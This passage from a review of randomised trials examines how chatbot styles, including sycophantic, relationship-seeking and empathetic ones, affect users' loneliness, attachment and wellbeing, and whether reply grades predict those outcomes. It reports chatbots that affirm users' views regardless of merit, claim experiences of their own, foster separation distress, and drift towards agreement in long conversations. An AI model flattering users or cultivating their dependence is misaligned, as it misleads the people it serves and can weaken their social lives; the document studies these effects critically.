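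Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction, with a multiplier that sets the strength. They chose this method because written instructions to be warm or cold are imprecise and users can override them. At +1 the chatbot joked, displayed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while at −1 it was cold and formal. A check with 297 people confirmed that the replies seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the multiplier rose and remained coherent. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional matters or UK policy. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single conversation and questioned them again a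 month later.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed users' views and reasoning whether or not this was warranted. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do harm. All three chatbots ran on the same OpenAI model. Its default replies lean towards agreement, so the neutral version needed a second pass to remove validating language.

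### How long the appeal lasts

After their first conversation, participants in the British trial rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the end of the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues call this *habituation*, in which a pleasure weakens with repetition.

That description fits only part of the change. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the reserved versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, the former fell by about 3.2 points and the latter rose by about 3.6, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the reserved versions. A developer who compared the two styles on new users for one session would overstate the lasting difference almost threefold.

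The chatbot's appeal was also rated highest at a multiplier of +0.5 and lower for the most relationship-seeking version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 would score about +0.28 on this scale, so a developer who followed these ratings from there would make its chatbot warmer. Helpfulness ratings, however, were the same for relationship-seeking and reserved versions throughout the month, so users seem to have judged a conversation's appeal separately from its usefulness.

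The effect of sycophancy did not wear off in the same way. In the American trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than users of the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. They also found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

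The British participants, by contrast, felt less understood each week, and the decline was faster with relationship-seeking AI. It isn't clear why the two trials had different results. Users may welcome agreement about their dilemmas for longer than they welcome jokes and simulated feelings, because they bring a new dilemma each time while the jokes become familiar. No trial has compared the two styles directly. A rating from the first session may overstate or understate how users will feel after a month, depending on what the chatbot does.

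Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them a partner at random. In two experiments, a total of 529 people talked to an AI for five minutes. Those who had preferred an AI found the conversation more empathic, enjoyable and satisfying than those who had preferred a human. Yet a language model gave the AI's replies to the two groups practically identical scores for empathy.

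The score in that analysis is a response-level grade based only on empathy. Replies with the same grade received different user ratings depending on what the users had wanted beforehand. People who ask for an AI probably differ from others in many ways, so the choice itself may not explain the difference. This could mislead a developer that tracks ratings over time. If users who dislike AI support leave, the average rating will rise even if the replies don't improve.

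### Attachment and the pull towards AI

The style that users found engaging also made them more attached. The table gives the main differences between the relationship-seeking and reserved versions in the British trial. The ratings and attachment measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus reserved |
|---|---|
| Engaging, averaged over the month | +7.40 points |
| Likeable, averaged over the month | +5.44 points |
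| Helpful, averaged over the month | +0.22 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.34 points |
| Separation distress | +6.04 points |
| Reliance | +2.71 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.47 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (95% CI −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (95% CI −0.02 to 0.10) |

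The extra separation distress, or sadness when conversations ended, is the most worrying of these. But the difference was modest, at 6 points out of 100, and could simply mean that users enjoyed themselves more. In the behavioural test at the end of the month, 44% of participants took the time to say goodbye to their chatbot, with no significant overall difference between relationship-seeking and reserved versions. One reason is that many users of the coldest version also said goodbye. Those goodbyes seem to have been unhappy, since 15.8% of the users who said them felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions.

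The subject of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. Talking about emotional matters rather than UK policy raised reliance by 8.61 points, about three times the effect of a relationship-seeking manner. The gap between topics widened from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Changing only the tone of replies may therefore leave much of the reliance in place. But people have more reason to return to a chatbot with a personal problem than with a view on taxation, so some of this difference may be healthy.

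Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by their individual trends, a check against misleading averages. They measured wanting by separation distress and liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot.

| Trend over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Wanting and liking both rose | 45.2% |
| Wanting and liking both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose without wanting | 13.8% |
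| Wanting rose while liking fell | 23.0% |

They regard the last pattern as a sign that dependency may be forming. Relationship-seeking AI caused one extra case for every 23 people who used it instead of a reserved version. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one extra case for every 11.

If nobody's feelings had changed and their answers only varied randomly from week to week, chance alone would put about a quarter of people in each row, so the 23% can't be taken as the share of users who were becoming dependent. The difference between the versions is more informative because the random variation affects both. That difference is about 4 people in 100, and the evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test, or about 0.05 in the usual two-sided test). The result is a good reason to look for the same pattern in a trial of users who are already attached. Only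 4% of this sample, about 80 people, had been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support.

Other trials suggest that talking to an AI about personal matters makes people more inclined to do it again. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1% of people who had just talked to an AI would choose one for a future emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. The team also looked at answers from the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial, who had said before and after the four weeks whether they would talk to an AI or a human about personal issues. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations had turned personal. In the American trial, people preferred friends and family to AI for advice, but the gap was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) smaller on a seven-point scale with sycophantic AI than with neutral AI.

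These preferences were stated in a survey and don't establish that anyone saw less of their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues measured both preferences and time spent with others in the same people, and found that only the preferences changed. Behaviour might change later. The shift might equally mean that people had learned what chatbots can do and would use them in addition to their friends.

The newest trial, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), varied how much information the chatbot had about the user. The 992 participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. But how competent, useful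 and close the chatbot seemed depended more on how many days people had used it than on which version they had. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people's answers would have changed without one.

Memory of earlier conversations had few effects in the British trial either, although participants noticed it. They rated how well the chatbot remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 if it had this memory and 33.0 if it didn't. Participants whose chatbot had no memory of them still rated it 13 points more personalised if it was a warmer, relationship-seeking version.

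In a pilot with 119 people for the DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they instructed it not to. A clinician grading the replies would probably approve of the change. But the researchers reasonably made it for every group, so the trial cannot show whether it helped users.

### Loneliness, wellbeing and time with people

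A month with relationship-seeking AI left people in about the same psychological state as a month with reserved AI. Kirk and colleagues combined scales of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into an emotional health score, and scales of loneliness and social connectedness into a social health score. On emotional health, the confidence interval rules out an average difference of more than 0.05 SD in either direction. On social health, it rules out harm of more than 0.02 SD and benefit of more than 0.10 SD. These limits are tight, since even giving up AI for two weeks changed loneliness by only about 0.10 SD in Zhao and colleagues' trial.

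Such an average could still barely change if only a small minority were harmed. If the one extra person in 23 with the dependency pattern became 0.4 SD lonelier and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by less than 0.02 SD, too little for this trial to have detected.

Relationship-seeking AI did lift people's mood during conversations about 2.5 points out of 100 more than reserved AI, but this effect shrank over the month too. The only significant difference in health came from the subject of conversation. People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who talked about policy.

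Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was no worse off, and the policy group was better off by about 0.09 SD. (The paper's confidence interval for the policy group, 0.08 to 0.25, doesn't fit that estimate, so one of the numbers must be a misprint.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed the benefit of doing something better with the time. This is only a suggestion, because nobody was randomly allocated between the two trials, and a month of daily tasks might affect people in ways that have nothing to do with AI.

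Fang and colleagues published their trial in March 2025 and revised the paper in October, and the two versions support different conclusions. In the first version, people who used a voice chatbot were significantly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used a text chatbot, although the advantage faded with heavy use. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent. The revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned mode or type of conversation, so citing the trial as evidence that voice chatbots relieve loneliness relies on a result the paper no longer reports.

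One reason to prefer the second version is that the first version's main analysis compared people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, even though the assigned mode itself changed how long they used it. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore an unusually keen user, while six minutes was about average for the engaging voice. If keen users tend to be lonelier, this comparison makes voice look protective even if it does nothing. The same problem arises in testing a surrogate, where comparing users who ended up with the same grade undoes the randomisation.

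The differences were also very small. The first version reported that the voices' advantage in loneliness was about 0.05 SD or less, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.02. A rough calculation suggests that differences this small should have fallen well short of significance, given about 327 people per mode and how closely final loneliness was tied to initial loneliness.

By the same calculation, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD in loneliness between two modes, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.05 SD. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

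The assigned condition changed how both the chatbot and its users behaved, as measured by automated classifiers that searched the messages for emotional cues. A response-level grade can detect only differences in what a chatbot writes, and measurable differences there do not necessarily lead to measurable differences in users after a month.

The revised paper reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. In the first version, they were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. Average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day, but the trial did not randomly assign how long people talked, so heavier use could have led to the worse outcomes or resulted from them. Something else could also have caused both, as when someone whose relationship ends in the second week turns to ChatGPT in the evenings and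 is lonelier in the fourth. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month does not account for events during the month.

Random assignment to the engaging voice instead of text increased chatbot use by 1.8 minutes a day and had no significant effect on outcomes. This counts slightly against the idea that time with a chatbot is harmful in itself. But the increase was small, and other differences between voice and text could have offset any harm from it.

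The sycophancy trial provides the clearest sign of harm from a style of reply. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered this measure as exploratory. Of their four primary outcomes, only the preference between AI and close people as advisers changed. Sycophantic AI had no significant effect on how well users felt other people understood them, on their intellectual humility or on how favourably they saw themselves. The styles also did not differ in their effect on users' emotional wellbeing. The finding about satisfaction needs replication before it is used to set policy.

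It is also unclear which chatbot produced the difference. The researchers tracked social satisfaction in surveys during the three weeks, but the group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, and the main results include no comparison with that group on this measure. If people without AI would have averaged 5.7, sycophantic AI made users less satisfied. If they would have averaged 5.5, sycophantic AI had no effect and neutral AI made users more satisfied, perhaps by helping them see the other side of an argument. The paper's title assumes the first reading. Both readings favour the neutral chatbot, so a developer choosing between the two styles doesn't need to know which is right, but it matters to anyone asking whether sycophantic AI is worse than no AI.

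Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell because friends compare poorly with a listener who always agrees. Users of the neutral chatbot felt that people understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots and not the gap, so something else may have affected both the gap and satisfaction. For example, a quarrel with a friend could make someone feel less understood by people and less satisfied with them, whatever the chatbot said.

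People in both groups spent almost the same amount of time with other people (a difference of 0.03 SD), so the trial found no social withdrawal. Three weeks may be too short for dissatisfaction to change how often people meet.

A much smaller trial found the opposite pattern. Users seemed to benefit more from the style they rated lower. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three WhatsApp coaches that encouraged people to exercise and differed only in empathy. The most empathetic one looked for moments when a user might welcome empathy, such as a self-critical remark, and responded as health professionals do. Over six weeks, 13 people tried the versions and often couldn't tell them apart. They often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more on average with the empathetic versions,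 and their intention to follow the coach's advice grew faster.

With only 13 participants, this trial is very weak evidence. Three versions can come in six orders, so at best about two people followed each order, and good weather or a growing habit of walking could easily be mistaken for an effect of empathy. Exercise is also a different goal from having company. The trial is interesting mainly because it isolates a quality that many experts rate highly in replies, and because it compares user ratings with something people did away from the chatbot.

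### User ratings, outcomes and the missing grade

These trials let readers compare a style's effect on user ratings with its effect on users' lives. No experts graded the replies for quality, so the last column is inferred from the criteria OpenAI has described and from what each chatbot was told to do.

| Comparison | Effect on user ratings | Effect on outcomes | Probable expert grade (inferred) |
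|---|---|---|---|
| Voice against text (Fang and colleagues) | No rating to compare, but users spent 1.2 to 1.8 more minutes a day with voice | No significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, dependence or problematic use | Similar |
| Relationship-seeking against reserved (Kirk and colleagues) | More engaging by 11 points at first and 4 later, but no more helpful | No detectable effect on emotional or social health, but more separation distress | Lower, except against the coldest version |
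| Sycophantic against neutral (Ibrahim and colleagues) | More understanding and helpful | Less satisfied with social life by 0.20 SD, with no change in time spent with others | Lower |
| Empathetic against non-empathetic coach (Li and colleagues) | Often less engaging and useful | Larger rise in step counts, in 13 people | Higher |

The style that users rated higher did not leave them measurably better off in any of these comparisons. This is evidence against using ratings as a surrogate for wellbeing, but there are very few comparisons. They use different ratings and outcomes, one has no rating, and another is based on 13 people, so it isn't possible to estimate a trial-level R² from them.

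The inferred grades are least certain for relationship-seeking AI. An expert would probably object to a chatbot that claims to have lived through things, and OpenAI's criteria would penalize one that encouraged a user to form an exclusive bond. But most conversations in the British trial probably contained neither, and an expert might well prefer a moderately warm reply to a cold one. OpenAI's automated test, which passes any reply without disallowed content, might give full marks to the coldest chatbot, even though that chatbot most often left people feeling worse after a goodbye.

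The grades that sycophantic replies would receive are easier to guess. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, which most clinicians would mark down. A grader concerned only with emotional reliance might still pass it, because a chatbot can endorse a user's foolish plan without encouraging the user to become attached to it. A grader who reads transcripts of a voice chatbot would not hear its tone.

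If these guesses are right, expert grades would have matched users' outcomes better than user ratings did. Experts would have graded the neutral chatbot above the sycophantic one and the empathetic coach above the other coach, and users of the higher-graded version had better outcomes in both comparisons. For relationship-seeking AI, higher grades would have been associated with less attachment but no improvement in health. However, it is easy to guess well when the results are already known. In a fair test, experts would grade the conversations without knowing which group they came from or how the users fared.

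No trial found so far has randomly assigned people to replies that experts had graded high or low. The British trial comes closest in method. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score replies from 100 AI models, and from their own steered versions, for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. They could raise or lower this score, and they measured outcomes for users randomly assigned to different levels of it. But the score measures how much a reply seeks a relationship, not how good the reply is. A developer could use the same design with its own grade if it could produce chatbots that differ in that grade and little else.

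The trials also compared styles that differ far more than two successive releases of ChatGPT probably do. A chatbot that agrees with everything is easy to tell from a neutral one, and users' scores differed by 0.20 SD between those two styles on the social measure that changed most. OpenAI's emotional-reliance training affects replies to a small share of messages from a small share of users, often by adding a sentence or rewording a question, so its effect on the average user is likely to be much smaller.

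## Trials that varied whether people use a chatbot

Nearly everyone in the trials of conversation style talked to a chatbot, so those trials can show which style is better for users but little about whether people are better off using a chatbot than not. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to a chatbot or another activity, or have paid regular users to stop. Some of these trials also compared versions of a chatbot. But the team that paid users to stop did not change the chatbot's replies, so better replies can't explain the fall in loneliness it found.

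### Relief after fifteen minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute chat with Jessie, a companion chatbot instructed to be caring and friendly. In an experiment with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie. It fell by 2.1 points with an assistant that ran on the same model but gave no emotional responses, and did not change significantly with a bot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

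Asking about loneliness before a chat may prompt people to report an improvement after it. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, and asked about loneliness only after the chat. Jessie's users had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 for users of the limited bot, so the immediate relief seems to be real.

The evidence for relief over a longer period is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the week-long experiment, 314 people completed seven daily chats with Jessie, and 362 people in a control group only reported their loneliness each day. Loneliness among Jessie's users averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The control group averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5, the only days for which the main text gives its averages. Jessie's users seem to have started each session about as lonely as people in the control group.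 Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, by 0.92 points a day with Jessie and 1.42 in the control group, so the chats did not speed up the decline. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, compared with 14%), probably because its daily session took 20 minutes and the control group's took less than two.

### Weeks of daily use

A team at the University of British Columbia (UBC), led by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li, tested whether such relief leads to lasting change. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the team randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Sam's instructions were to listen, validate feelings and check in, as a caring friend would.

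Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but after two weeks only those who had texted another student were less lonely. UBC's account gives no effect sizes, but 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and about 2% among those who used Sam or kept a journal. These percentages are hard to compare with results from other trials, but if the students began at about 40 on the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale, the difference of 7 percentage points would be nearly 3 points on that scale, or roughly 0.2 SD.

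Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that Sam also showed more engagement, and that the students wrote eight to ten messages a day whether they were chatting with Sam or a person. Someone grading the messages for warmth would have ranked Sam above the human partners, but the human partners relieved loneliness and Sam did not.

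Li attributes this to people's need to give support as well as receive it. The students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner. A fellow student can also offer things a chatbot can't, such as an invitation to a study group, and a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details. These explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test them separately. Meeting briefly beforehand may also have helped the human pairs, and De Freitas notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions.

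The result doesn't rule out a small benefit or harm to loneliness from using Sam. With about 99 students in each group and the retest correlation of 0.83 given earlier for the UCLA scale, the margin of error for the comparison with journaling would be about ±0.16 SD. The students were also not especially lonely at the start, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks that companions might still help more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

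*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reported a similar null result for a commercial companion chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days, and used time-stamped screenshots to check that they did. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

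This trial was even less able to detect small effects. Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups' scores at each survey without adjusting for participants' starting scores, so the trial would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD. It is decent evidence against an effect of 0.5 SD, which some of the more alarmed commentary on companion chatbots would lead readers to expect.

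Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one week (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two. The difference was gone by the end of the trial. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, which would be encouraging. But the questions were only about wanting company "right now", so users could have meant Replika's company.

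The paper's main finding concerns *anthropomorphism*, attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. In the Replika group, people who began with a stronger wish to connect attributed more feeling and consciousness to the chatbot, and people who attributed more also reported a larger effect on their social lives. In a mediation analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for slightly more than half of the link between the initial wish to connect and the reported effect.

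Nobody randomly assigned people to see Replika as human, so some other trait could explain both how human they found it and how much impact they reported. Users also judged the impact themselves, so the finding mainly shows who believes that a chatbot has changed their social life. People who anthropomorphised Replika more tended to think it had helped their relationships, but their scores on the social health scale were no different. Even in the control group, people who attributed more human qualities to the word games reported a larger social impact from them, which suggests that some participants give higher answers to everything.

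Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, while 62% of the control group had kept playing word games. Three weeks of daily use therefore rarely created a habit in people who had not sought out a companion chatbot, but this may not hold for people who download one because they are lonely.

Two other reports disagree about what happens over longer periods. The psychology news site PsyPost describes a study in which people who followed a programme of activities with Replika were less lonely at one, three and five months than a group offered counselling and health education. The programme included psychological assessments as well as conversation, so the difference may not come from companionship. The result would also be weaker evidence if participants were not randomly assigned to Replika. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the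 moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on an experiment by the economics research network CESifo that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. Chatting with a bot could leave people feeling better about the conversation but lonelier. If the experiment had two equal groups, it could have detected a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the effect might be real but too small for any user to notice.

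### Advice that people follow

A reply might also improve someone's life through what it leads them to do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this with 2,302 people. Each person had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

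Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. On a combined wellbeing score, the group that discussed a problem was 0.09 units below the control group straight after the conversation and no different from it at the follow-up (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Discussing a real problem therefore did no more lasting good than discussing hobbies. Because the control group also used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether talking to GPT-4o is better than not talking to it.

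People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than those who ignored it, but the same was true for advice about hobbies. People with the energy to act on a suggestion may already have been improving.

This trial comes unusually close to comparing grades directly with outcomes. The researchers hired clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to write criteria for harmful advice and grade example replies. They used these to train an automated grader, which checked every message before the participant saw it. After manual review, only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and the researchers had replaced these before they reached anyone. Although the advice was nearly perfect by this standard, participants who received it were no better off than those who chatted about hobbies.

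The grader assessed harm, not helpfulness, so better grades would not necessarily mean better wellbeing. The comparison between GPT-4o with and without personal information about the user is more informative. Providing this information raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 units but did not change the rate of harmful advice, so the safety grade alone would not have revealed this small benefit.

### Two weeks without AI

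Giving people a chatbot for a few weeks may not reveal the effects of years of use. Zhao and colleagues instead recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

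For 84.4% of participants, productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Two weeks without AI compared with one day | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 SD | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 SD | 0.02 |
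| Social support | +0.10 SD | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | 0.05 |
| Social interactions per day (daily surveys) | +0.15 SD | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising (daily surveys) | +0.13 SD | 0.08 |
| Time spent working (daily surveys) | −0.05 SD | 0.58 |

This is the best experimental evidence so far that chatbot use displaces contact with people. The gaps in daily interactions and in time spent socialising both widened over the two weeks. When participants described what had changed, only 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to people instead of a chatbot, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life.

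The effect on loneliness is small and fairly uncertain. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. They also replaced their preregistered analysis with one that used all the surveys, although an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar estimates.

Uneven dropout is another concern. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey of the intervention period, compared with 74% of the control group. The two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 for staying off AI, and the control group $5.71. If loneliness was falling fastest among the controls who dropped out, those who remained would make the control group look lonelier than it was. By a rough calculation, this could not easily explain the whole result, because the extra 12% who dropped out would need to have improved by about 0.74 SD more than the controls who stayed. A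 smaller difference could still account for part of the effect.

Expectations are harder to rule out, because participants knew how long they had gone without AI. Someone who believes that screens isolate people might report feeling less isolated after abstaining. Having the control group abstain for a day reduces this problem but can't remove it. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing, which counts somewhat against this explanation, since people who wanted to report that abstinence had done them good would probably have reported better moods too.

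The fall in loneliness could still be important despite that null result. If general wellbeing rises by half as much as loneliness falls, a 0.10 SD fall in loneliness would raise wellbeing by only 0.05 SD, too little for this trial to detect reliably. Losing a useful tool could also have annoyed people enough to cancel out a benefit. Two weeks after the trial, when AI was available again, the two-week group felt more competent and autonomous than the control group, but their general wellbeing still did not differ significantly.

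The larger effect on loneliness at that point may not mean that the benefit grew, because the two estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error and the second comes from the 442 people who answered the later survey. It's also unclear what would have sustained the benefit, since participants' ChatGPT logs showed no significant lasting reduction in use. New social habits could have sustained it, or a lingering belief that the break had been good for them.

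Zhao and colleagues also examined whether socialising explained the fall in loneliness. More time with people after one week accounted for about a quarter of the effect at the end of the trial, and greater satisfaction with that time accounted for about half. The analysis was exploratory, and in the main results neither time with people nor satisfaction with it showed a statistically significant change on average. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to see more people, so someone whose mood lifted for another reason might go out more in the first week and feel less lonely in the second.

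The trial may also have missed the users who matter most to OpenAI's emotional-reliance criteria. Everyone who joined had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who couldn't bear to be without ChatGPT probably stayed away. (OpenAI helped to fund the participants' payments, but Zhao and colleagues state that it had no role in the design or analysis.)

The trials that gave people a chatbot found no sign that it displaced human contact. Guingrich and Graziano found no harm to social health, and the trial of sycophantic AI found no change in time spent with others. One way to reconcile the results is that ten minutes of assigned chat mostly replaces other idle time, while a settled habit of asking ChatGPT first replaces questions that people used to ask each other. Consistent with this, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. But this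 is one comparison within one trial, and another team should repeat it before anyone bases policy on it.

### Loneliness without a change in the replies

The trial by Zhao and colleagues varied whether people used a chatbot and left the replies themselves unchanged. If their estimate is right, people became less lonely because they received fewer replies. Most of the replies they missed would have been about work, shopping or dinner, and a grader checking for emotional reliance would have no reason to mark these down. For example, a good answer about how long to roast a chicken deserves full marks even if the user would otherwise have called their mother to ask. More helpful answers might even strengthen the effect of chatbot use on loneliness by giving people less reason to ask anyone else, though nobody has tested this.

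A response policy can affect loneliness this way by changing how people use the chatbot and their contact with other people, and a grade measures neither. That alone doesn't make the grade a bad guide for choosing between two response policies, because Zhao and colleagues varied access to AI, whereas a developer varies how the chatbot answers. These effects matter to the developer's choice only if one policy leads people to use the chatbot more, or for different things, than the other.

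Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. If loneliness rises in proportion to time, then by a rough calculation each daily minute adds at most about 0.007 SD. At that rate, the engaging voice in the MIT and OpenAI trial, which added 1.8 minutes a day compared with text, would raise loneliness by about 0.01 SD. The invented policy in the earlier example of the surrogate paradox added 8 minutes, and the resulting harm would almost exactly cancel the benefit of its better replies.

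However, minutes of use may be the wrong measure, since giving up AI did not reduce loneliness more among people who had used it for longer each day. The effect may depend instead on which questions people stop asking each other. If so, two policies could produce the same grades and hours of use but leave users with different amounts of human company.

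## From single replies to months of conversation

Most of the trials described so far lasted four weeks or less, but someone attached to a chatbot may talk to it for years. Even a response-level grade that identified bad replies perfectly wouldn't show how many of them such a user receives or what their combined effect is.

### How lapses add up

In this invented example, an attached user receives 20 replies a week that fall under the emotional-reliance policy, or 520 in 26 weeks. Call a reply that breaks the policy a lapse. If the chatbot complies 50% of the time, the user meets 260 lapses. At 97% compliance, the user meets about 15.6. (These are roughly the before and after rates in OpenAI's October 2025 test, not rates in ordinary use.)

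Raising compliance from 50% to 97% prevents 94% of the lapses, but the user still encounters them regularly. If lapses occur at random, there is a 46% chance of at least one in any given week. Heavier use also brings more lapses. Someone who receives 333 relevant replies a week, or about 48 a day, would have 260 lapses at 97% compliance, as many as the first user has at 50% over the same period.

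How much the better grade helps users depends on how lapses cause harm, which nobody has measured. The table shows five possibilities, again with invented numbers. Harm is the increase in loneliness after 26 weeks, in standard deviations.

| How harm arises | Harm at 50% compliance | Harm at 97% compliance | Benefit of the better grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lapse adds 0.001 SD | 0.260 | 0.016 | 0.244 |
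| Every lapse after the 100th adds 0.001 SD | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Every lapse after the 300th adds 0.001 SD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The tenth lapse adds 0.20 SD and no other lapse matters | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Only hours of use matter | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

The grade rises by 47 points in every row, but the benefit ranges from 0.244 SD to zero. If all the harm comes from the tenth lapse, better-graded replies hardly help, because about 19 in 20 users still reach a tenth lapse within 26 weeks. The last row assumes that people use the chatbot for 30 minutes a day under both policies and that each daily minute adds 0.007 SD of loneliness, the upper estimate from the trial in which people gave up AI.

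A four-week trial could underestimate or overestimate the benefit of a better chatbot. In four weeks, a user encounters 40 lapses from a chatbot with 50% compliance and 2.4 from one with 97%. If harm begins after the 100th lapse, the trial finds no benefit, because users of the worse chatbot don't reach that point until the tenth week. If the tenth lapse causes all the harm, the trial finds a benefit of 0.20 SD, but nearly all of it disappears by week 26 because users of the better chatbot have reached their tenth lapse too.

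### Why attached users may not get the average

In the example, every relevant reply is equally likely to be a lapse. In practice, the likelihood may depend on the conversation's length, what the chatbot remembers and which style the user has chosen.

*Drift* is a gradual change in a chatbot's replies as a conversation gets longer, for instance towards agreeing with whatever the user says. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which users mentioned mounting stress or lost sleep, or asked for a sanity check, and the chatbot carried on in the same enthusiastic tone. These cases are extreme, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

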